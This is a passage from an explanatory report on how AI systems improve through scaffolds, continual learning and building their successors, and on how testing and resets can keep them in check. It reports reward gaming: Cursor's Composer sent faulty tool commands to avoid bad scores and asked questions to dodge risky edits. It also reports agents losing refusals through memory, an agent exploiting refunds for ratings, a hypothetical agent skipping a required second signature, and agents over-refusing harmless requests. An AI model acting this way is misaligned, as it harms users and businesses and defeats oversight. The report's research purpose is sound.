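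The models' weights stayed fixed during the search. The agents improved their editing tool so that it could view or replace a few lines instead of handling the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task, using earlier attempts to inform later ones, and to have a model choose the best. Some of the improvement therefore came from extra computing, and the better agents cost more to run.

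When the original agent did all the rewriting, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 39.0 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the rewriter getting better. Letting improved agents do the rewriting added another 11 points, which is some evidence that they are better at making further improvements. When the search kept only the latest working agent, without an archive, the best score was just 23.0 per cent. Scores fell twice along the line of agents that led to the best one, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements could have missed it.

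The best agent from the SWE-bench search also worked with other models. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The second result should worry testers because, with the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search, which scored 20.0 per cent. When both used the new scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 9.5 points ahead. A developer who tested both models with only the simple scaffold would have missed this difference, and someone else could later reveal it by building a better one. On Polyglot, scaffolds transferred poorly between models. The best agent from that search, which used o3-mini for the test tasks, improved two Claude models by only a little over one point each.

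One run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, and the task was always to write better code. The o1 model could see the hidden tests when it proposed improvements, which might have allowed cheating, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that an agent had stored the answers. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits. They warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

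### More time and more copies

A user can also give the same system more computing time. The network can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, the scaffold can have it make many attempts, or several copies can work at once.

Davidson and colleagues give an extreme example from AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming competitions. It generates many candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the question, and submits a few of the rest. A small version that generated a million candidates outperformed a version about 30 times larger that generated a thousand. They estimate that the larger version took roughly 100 times as much computing power to train.

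But extra attempts don't always help so much. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on a shopping website, Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory succeeded on 39.0 per cent of tasks. If each attempt at each task had an independent 39 per cent chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 0.92

But when the agent made five attempts and picked the best, it scored only 42.2 per cent. Some tasks are too hard for the model no matter how often it tries, and it may not recognise a correct attempt. With the notes in ReasoningBank, the extra attempts helped more, and the score rose from 49.7 per cent with one attempt to 55.1 per cent with five.

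Extra copies can even lower performance. Brilliantov and colleagues gave one GLM 5.2 agent 24 hours for each machine-learning competition, and it earned a medal-level score 55.7 per cent of the time. Three independent copies reached 52.4 per cent, but three that could message each other reached only 33.3 per cent. The copies shared one computer and may have competed for its processor, but much of the loss came from choosing the wrong result to submit. When the researchers used the hidden test scores to pick the best result, the copies that could message each other reached 53.0 per cent.

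More attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one worked, as it is for some dangerous tasks. A program guessing the password to an email account doesn't need good judgement to recognise the right one, because the account opens. For such tasks, a system's poor judgement about its own work would be little protection against someone who could afford to run it a million times.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

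A clear recent example is the ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on 3 September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules by exploring, then win without wasting moves. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two main harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Astra chooses what to write down as it plays, and the harness carries those notes forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so Astra can keep building on its earlier work. Users can also set the model's reasoning effort.

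| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

ARC Prize highlights the best score for each harness, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, but these scores come from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 45.1 points at high effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast, so extra computing cannot explain the improvement. With the Standard harness, Astra probably had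 to redo much of its earlier reasoning.

The comparison shows that a test result can depend heavily on the harness. A developer who tested Astra at low effort with the Standard harness would have recorded a score of 17.5 per cent, while a customer using the same model and effort setting with the Provider Adapter would have had a system that scored 98.0 per cent.

This result does not show Astra improving over time, since these were separate runs with different software. It also does not show that a good harness can make any model perform this well. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared that figure with Astra's 99.9 per cent and so mixed the effects of the new model and the harness. With the Standard harness,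 Astra scored 54.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger difference than the change of harness made. Telling whether a weaker model could benefit as much from the Provider Adapter would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score with it.

The games are also much simpler than most real-world work, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize therefore does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

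ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote its own programs to find its way, to handle the combat rules and the guards' patrols, and then to check its predictions against what happened. A rule limiting a system to a fixed list of tools would have to specify whether a programming language counts as one tool or as all the tools the system can write with it.

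### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare ten extra points on a coding test with ten on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement. To calculate it, they:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* and measure its score without the enhancement.
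2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same amount, *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If an assistant with a new tool matches a model that took five times as much computing power to train, the gain is 5. The method assumes that each developer used its training budget as efficiently as possible. Otherwise, a large gain might only mean that the developer used its budget poorly.

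Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and for some it was more than 20. But several involved fine-tuning, a short round of further training that changes the weights. Toolformer and WebGPT, for example, learned to use tools through fine-tuning that took at most about a thousandth of the compute used in the original training. Prompting a model to reason step by step didn't change the weights and had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. An agent that searched through possible solutions had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, using about 80 times as much compute per answer.

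These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their numbers are lower limits from comparing a small enhanced model with a larger plain one. Researchers may also have published the tests on which their methods looked best. Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate exact gains for a mathematics model that used both fine-tuning and majority voting, and one calculation gave a factor of 1.2 million. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge gain can mean that extra training does little for a particular skill. Giving a model a calculator could produce an enormous compute-equivalent gain on a test of adding long columns of numbers without making the model any better at planning a crime.

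For the same reason, multiplying the gains from several enhancements is not a reliable way to estimate how capable a system might become. Two enhancements may fix the same weakness, and Davidson and colleagues say the total benefit of combining them is unclear.

A later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), covers models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. The central estimate was about 10 times as much, within a range from 1 to 100. On a test of difficult science questions, the improvement of OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, was equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute.

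Only part of this gain is available with fixed weights, because training a model to reason changes them. To separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, which doesn't change the weights. Extended thinking increased the model's output by a factor of 10 to 20. Longer thinking accounted for about half of the gain, and reasoning training for the rest. The two effects multiply, so if a tenfold gain were split evenly, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. About a tenth of the tests it examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning models.

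### Whether a fixed model sets a ceiling

One could respond that a better harness only brings out ability the model already had. This seems broadly right for Astra, because the Provider Adapter kept more of Astra's own reasoning and did not supply the rules of the games. It fits the dental assistant less well, because the assistant could not have known the insurer's codes without the examples.

Developers could discover hidden ability before release by testing the model with the best harnesses available, but they could not test what it would do with information that did not exist yet. A system that passed a test because it could not break into a computer might later be able to do so with a better harness or new information.

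Still, a fixed model probably limits how much a system can improve. A network can only use examples it can interpret, and a scaffold that generates a thousand plans will not help if the model never produces a good one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model's abilities limit their machine, and suggest that future versions might also rewrite the training process.

There is some evidence of a limit to how much a better scaffold can improve a fixed model's software work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists a score of 82.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.7 with a minimal scaffold. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7 per cent with a scaffold from its own developer. That scaffold had added 10.9 points to the older model's score, while switching to the newer model added 29.2 points without a better scaffold.

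Specialised scaffolds also seem to add less to strong models. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 tasks involving the software that runs AI models. Both solved 75.5 per cent with a minimal scaffold, but 73.6 and 69.8 per cent respectively with their own developers' coding tools. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to find unreported faults, found that the choice of model explained most of the variation between agents. It found no sign that more time alone would close the gap, although with 40 tasks it could have missed a small effect.

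Brilliantov and colleagues provide the most carefully controlled evidence. Once their agent could read files and run code, more elaborate search methods, helper agents and extra copies brought no statistically significant improvement. The researchers then compared a single session of a plain coding agent with four specialised systems, using the same models, computers and time limits. None of the four beat the plain agent with any of the frontier models. With the smaller Gemma 4, one specialised system averaged higher, though the difference could have been chance. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training for coding work has taught strong models to do much of what designers used to build into scaffolds.

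This helps testers, who may be able to learn most of what a strong model can do on such tasks without trying hundreds of complicated scaffolds. It also means that banning complicated scaffolds might achieve little, because a strong model with access to files and a programming language can organise the work itself.

But the ceiling may be higher for other kinds of work. Hu and colleagues found that when agents had to repair a known fault, elaborate scaffolds helped weaker models the most. When agents had to build a whole program or solve a more open-ended task, strong models sometimes gained more, because weaker ones could not use the added scaffolding. Astra's results show that even a strong model can perform much worse in a harness that does not suit it. The tests that suggest a ceiling mostly last hours and begin from a clean state, so they are weak evidence about a system that has spent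 a year collecting notes.

Developers would also need to know where the ceiling is before releasing a system, but a test with today's best scaffold gives only a lower limit. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a "safety buffer" by introducing protections while a model's measured abilities are still below the level developers consider dangerous. The buffer would have to be large enough to cover improvements that nobody has invented yet.

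## Models that change their own weights in use

A fixed model limits improvement, but that limit may not hold if the weights keep changing after release, as they do in many designs for continual learning. Most language models do not learn this way. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. The dental assistant's notes only partly make up for this, because the assistant has to reread them before each task, however many tasks it has done.

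In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this has to change if AI is to go much beyond human ability. They think developers will soon have used up most of the human writing that could improve a strong model, and that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to discover what people don't know. They want agents to learn from the results of their own actions over "streams" of experience that last for years. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep and heart rate for months and adjust its advice based on what worked. Silver and Sutton count both weight updates and adaptation in context as learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

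Employers have a plainer reason to want such agents. A worker who forgets everything each evening needs the same instructions every morning.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities as it trains on new material. Suppose the clinic retrains its assistant every night on the day's bookings. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce errors on bookings, but the same weights also help the assistant write polite letters and refuse callers who ask for another patient's records. If the training material contains no letters or refusals, nothing in the training preserves those abilities. Because developers mostly instil refusals through training, further training can remove them.

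### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL, in which a model writes the material for its own training. They call each piece of material a self-edit. To add the facts in a passage to the model's weights, SEAL works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A training program updates the weights on that list.
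3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program tries several lists for each passage, finds the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more lists like it.

Steps 1 to 3 teach the model the passage. Step 4 teaches it to write better lessons.

Zweiger and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on passages from the SQuAD reading test. Without the passages, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on a passage alone raised the score only to 33.5 per cent. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7 per cent, and two rounds of step 4 raised it to 47.0 per cent. Using statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a score of 46.3 per cent.

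In a second experiment, an even smaller model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Instead of writing statements, it chose how to rotate, flip or resize the examples to make more practice material, and chose settings such as how fast to learn. After the equivalent of step 4, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only saw the examples in its context. But the test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that this model could solve with good training settings. With settings chosen by people, it solved them all. SEAL therefore learned to choose good settings, which is less impressive than learning to solve puzzles that had been beyond the model.

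SEAL does not overcome forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, though they did not collapse. It is also slow, because testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. Finding out which self-edits worked requires questions with known answers, though Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too.

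People still supply the passages and run the loop, so SEAL is some way from a machine that decides to rewrite itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold. But like SEAL, the study restricts the model to choosing training data and settings.

### Test-time training

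In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights using the input it is processing. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) explains that the training signal comes from the input, so nobody has to supply correct answers. When the dental assistant receives a 400-page insurance policy, for example, the software splits it into chunks, and the network predicts each word of a chunk from the words before it. The software uses the errors to adjust a small set of "fast weights", then moves on to the next chunk. After the last chunk, the fast weights hold a compressed record of the policy, which the network uses to answer questions.

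Researchers published several versions of test-time training in 2026. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses some of an existing model's weights as the fast weights, so developers can add the method without training a model from scratch. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses extra training to prepare a model for this kind of updating. In the self-guided version, the model first picks out the relevant passages and trains only on those. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports a model that could still find a hidden password more than 90 per cent of the time in texts eight times as long as those it had trained on. The largest model in the paper had 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

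These updates usually don't last. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a similar design, says that typically no learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared, and calls the process "test time memorization". Behrouz and colleagues classify it as a form of in-context learning that uses weights. A rule against changing weights in use would therefore forbid a system that forgets a document as soon as it has answered a question about it, but permit one that keeps written notes for ten years.

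Developers could also keep the changed weights. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) describes earlier proposals to turn temporary knowledge from the context into permanent updates. It also warns that writing a particular text into the weights often damages a model's general ability to follow instructions. The clinic's assistant might learn the policy perfectly but become less reliable at following the instruction never to read out patients' records.

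### Networks with fast and slow parts

*Titans* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes a network with several kinds of memory, including a module whose weights change as the model reads. The module makes larger changes for surprising inputs, measuring surprise by how strongly an input would push the weights to change. The system can handle more than two million tokens.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) got less encouraging results in *Titans Revisited*, an independent test. They rebuilt the design at small scale because Google had not released its code. The memory module improved results, but when they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new text, scores changed only in the fourth decimal place and eventually began to fall. The frozen parts may have been unable to use what the memory had stored. The researchers had limited hardware and had to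 guess at details missing from the original description, so a better implementation may get more out of the memory.

Behrouz and colleagues extend the idea to a range of speeds. They replace a standard block of the network with a chain of blocks, each of which has its own update interval, *C*. A block stays as it is for *C* tokens and then changes according to

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of the error gradients over the last *C* tokens)

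where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. In the dental assistant, one block might update every hundred tokens and follow the current conversation, another every hundred thousand and pick up the week's routine, and a third hardly ever. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes, since its attention to the context adjusts with every token and its stored knowledge never changes.

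The slow blocks are meant to reduce forgetting. If the fast block loses a fact while learning something else, a slower block may still hold it, and in some versions of the design the fast block can recover it. Behrouz and colleagues' Hope architecture combines these blocks with a module that generates its own training targets and learning rates. They also adapted existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and tested them on sorting text into categories that were introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The adapted models were more accurate than the other continual-learning methods in the comparison, but sorting bank queries is a much simpler task than running an office for a year.

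Behrouz and colleagues conclude that a system that changes its own weights in use has no clear boundary between training and deployment. Drexler's reassurance that developers can separate learning from competence fits how most companies build AI systems now, but such designs would remove that separation.

### A product that retrains on its users

At least one company already retrains a widely used model on data from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, a data-science site, dates the description to March 2026.

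Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations between users and the current version of Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards, uses these to adjust all the weights, and tests the new version. If no test score has dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. In a trial against the older version, users kept 2.28 per cent more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, according to the company. These gains are small, but each cycle takes five hours, which allows for more than 400 updates in 90 days.

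Cursor tests whether a new version of its model has got worse. A safeguard against self-improvement would also have to stop a version that had improved too much at something dangerous, and a company has little commercial reason to test for that.

The live training also produced behaviour that Cursor did not want. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent a faulty command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by sending faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation. That is plausible when the gaming annoys users, but users would be less likely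 to complain about an unsafe shortcut that saved them time.

### One test, many versions

Test results for a model whose weights are about to change apply only to the version tested. At Cursor's pace of one new version every five hours, a two-week safety test would be more than 60 versions out of date by the time it finished.

Copies can also diverge. Composer is a single model that Cursor updates centrally, but the company is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. If a developer rents an agent to 500 offices and each copy learns from its own office, there will be 500 different models after the first night. The developer could test a sample, but might miss a dangerous copy. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that keep written lessons, where average performance could rise while a few agents became much worse, because one bad lesson affected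 many later decisions.

Finally, a system may become less willing to refuse harmful requests even if nobody trains it on anything harmful.

### Measuring the loss of safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. They call such unintended harmful change "misevolution". They studied changes to the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and the workflow, which is the fixed sequence of steps in which a scaffold uses the model. In most of the experiments, they ran safety tests before and after applying existing self-improvement methods.

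Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained on material they produced themselves. In one method, called Absolute-Zero, a model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. Every model did worse on the safety tests after this kind of training, although the material contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers tested two of the models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually. Some of the Absolute-Zero models began as "base" models, which have usually had little safety training to lose, so a computer-using agent called SEAgent gives clearer evidence. After training itself, it followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

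The effect of memory was larger. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped, but its weights did not change. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write malicious programs. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share it fulfilled rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the notes, it neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter, perhaps because its programs were faulty or harmless. If they were faulty, a more skilled agent with the same notes would have done more damage.

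An agent's memory can also lead it to please people in ways that harm them. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which a questionable action had earned good ratings, and gave seven leading models a new request in the same setting. In one case, an agent that had been praised for calming patients advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and in none without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in normal use.

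They also ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its safety remained stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a small test of a single agent, but a developer who had tested it at round 50 would have had no warning.

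The tool experiments are weaker evidence of change over time. Eight leading models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it where security mattered, for example to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the 25 cases. Many of these failures may only show that the original code was insecure, though an agent that saves such a tool will repeat the mistake. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular public software and offered it to six models as a source of new tools, the model that refused most often did so only 7.28 per cent of the time.

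A search program spent 20 rounds looking for the workflow, or sequence of steps, that gave the best results on coding problems. It settled on having the model make three attempts and combine them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents came to make several attempts and choose the best. With this workflow, the share of malicious requests the model refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal.

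Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent. A short round of safety training after self-training raised another model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

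### Later tests of misevolution

The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has adopted the term "misevolution" and tests models for it through memory and tools. The most thorough follow-up is *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They studied seven models with fixed weights and let them collect experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. One of the two memory systems they used was ReasoningBank, the bank of notes that raised success rates in Ouyang and colleagues' tests.

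All seven models became less safe on all three safety tests. On one test, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of harmful web tasks before gathering experience and 50 per cent afterwards, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17 to 23 per cent. The changes were smaller than in Shao and colleagues' coding experiment but appeared in many more models. None of the models recovered on its own, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

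Longer prompts can make models less careful, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful web tasks, almost the same as at the start, so the content of the notes must have caused the decline. The notes described how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Some of the measured loss of safety was a gain in capability, because the notes simply helped the agent format its commands properly and so complete harmful tasks it had previously failed.

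When agents also kept notes on harmful requests they had refused, they behaved more safely but began to refuse harmless requests too. No clinic would pay for an assistant that refused to tell Mr Hall the time of his own appointment, even if it were safer.

Harmful tasks can also leave traces in the notes. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes pairs of tasks that test for this. An agent might learn a "monitoring" procedure from a task in which it secretly collected data, then reuse the procedure when someone asks for ordinary monitoring. A person checking the second request would see nothing suspicious in it.

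### An office agent over 90 nights

Suppose an accountancy firm rents an agent that answers email, fixes spreadsheets and pays invoices. Every night, the developer's software trains it on the work that staff approved that day. The contract contains the rule "no self-improvement".

Before release, testers measured how often the agent could get into locked files without the password. It succeeded in 5 per cent of 200 attempts, and the testers consider anything above 20 per cent dangerous. The agent picks up related skills from its daily work on spreadsheets and scripts, so its true success rate rises by 0.3 percentage points a night, reaching 32 per cent on night 90.

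The agent breaks a rule against any change to its weights on the first night, even if it learns only the layout of the firm's invoices. It never breaks a rule that forbids only deliberate self-enhancement, because the developer's software decides when to train and on what. A SEAL-style agent would be a harder case because it would write its own training exercises, though only on the developer's instructions.

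A rule about measured ability leads to different results. With 200 attempts per test, the gain since release becomes statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level on about night 18. The agent reaches the danger level on night 50. A tester who compared each night only with the one before could miss the change, because the nightly gain of 0.3 points is much smaller than the chance differences of 4 points or more between tests.

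The worst night might be one on which the agent gains no new ability. Suppose staff praise the agent for paying bills quickly, and on night 60 it stops waiting for the second signature that the firm requires. It could always send payments, so a rule against self-improvement, read as a limit on ability, does not cover this change, even though it puts the firm's money at risk.

If a rule says the agent must stay no more capable than it was when tested, the agent literally breaks it on night 1, when it gains its first 0.3 points. But no affordable test could detect this, and such a small gain would do little harm. A rule would protect the firm better if it named the abilities the firm was worried about, set a limit for each somewhat below the danger level, and required comparing the agent with the version that passed the original test. The firm would also need a separate rule about behaviour,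 to cover the missing signature, and a schedule for testing the agent against both rules.

### Limiting, undoing and resetting the updates

Developers who want continual learning could limit how far updates move the weights. In Behrouz and colleagues' design, a learning rate close to zero keeps each block near its original state. The limit would have to apply to the total distance from the tested version, because 90 small changes can add up to a large one. Distance is still a poor measure of danger, since a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

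Another option is to confine learning to a narrow adapter, as SEAL does. In the common low-rank design, the original weights stay frozen and training changes only a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 65,000 numbers together, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter is easy to store, compare and remove, and without it the developer has exactly the model that passed the test. But an adapter with few weights can still have a large effect. Zweiger and colleagues' adapters took a model from solving none of its puzzles to solving most of them. A developer could load the office agent's adapter only for invoices, which would keep whatever it learned there out of the agent's other work. The adapter would still affect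 invoice payments, where the second signature went missing.

Developers can also save each night's version so they can undo a bad update. They could have returned Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent to its state at round 50, for example. But someone has to notice the problem first, and going back would not have recovered the refunds. Checking every update before accepting it can also help. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, such safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that got through, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the share of useful improvements that the agents missed from zero to 16.5 per cent.

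Periodic resets are the most effective way to keep a test result meaningful. If the firm restored the tested version every seventh night, the agent's success rate with locked files would never rise above about 7 per cent. The reset would have to cover the agent's notes and saved tools as well as its weights, since Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe without any change to their weights. In a network with fast and slow blocks, clearing only the fast ones might not be enough, because the design lets knowledge return to them from the slow ones.

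A weekly reset would not prevent a sudden failure like the one at round 60 if the bad lesson came early in the week. It would also erase the learning the firm was paying for, such as the invoice layout. The firm could preserve a short list of facts that someone had read and approved, such as the layout and the clients' addresses, but the agent would still lose everything else it had learned each week.

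## Retraining and the building of successors

Resetting the accountancy firm's agent every week would not stop the developer from training a better agent elsewhere and installing it in the spring. The developer might have the current agent's model write the training software, invent practice invoices and mark the new agent's answers. The old agent would be no more capable than when it started, but the firm would have a much more capable replacement.

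People and models build a successor together, and the successor may then help build the next one, without any system altering itself.

### What AI does at each step

Developers go through roughly the same steps for every large model, and AI can contribute to all of them:

1. Researchers try out ideas on small models, such as a new network design, before paying for an expensive training run. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes a project called autoresearch, in which agents run such experiments themselves to reduce a model's errors on a test set.
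2. The developer collects and filters training data. Models can write more of it, much as SEAL's model wrote statements about a passage.
3. Engineers write the software that spreads the training over thousands of chips. Models now write a lot of this code, including kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip.
4. The chips adjust the new model's weights for weeks or months. A model can watch for faults, but most of this step is computing.
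5. The developer gives the new model further training on practice tasks, with rewards for good answers. Earlier models can write the tasks and grade the answers.
6. Testers look for weaknesses. Models can write test questions, play the part of an attacker and mark the results.

An AI model that helps with chip software mostly makes training its successor faster or cheaper, whereas one that helps with grading can affect what the successor tries to do. If an older model gives a new agent high marks for paying bills without waiting for a required second signature, the new agent will learn to skip the signature, though nobody at the company wanted that.

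### Measuring AI's share of the work

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that engineers merged (accepted into the company's shared software) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

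Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, estimated how much more research the extra code made possible. In every economic model he used, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. He says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but a second person did not.

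Writing code is a smaller responsibility than deciding what to build. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's contribution. Six months of such ratings are weak support for extending the trend to predict that Claude will lead most of the research by the middle of 2027.

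METR (2026) warns that programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can also be quite unreliable. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

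Open-ended research seems harder for AI than programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, but they suggest why a company might have a model write most of its code but lead a much smaller part of its research.

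### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of these figures measures whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR tried to find out by working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its report on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and internal surveys, and interviewed staff about 15 times.

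METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

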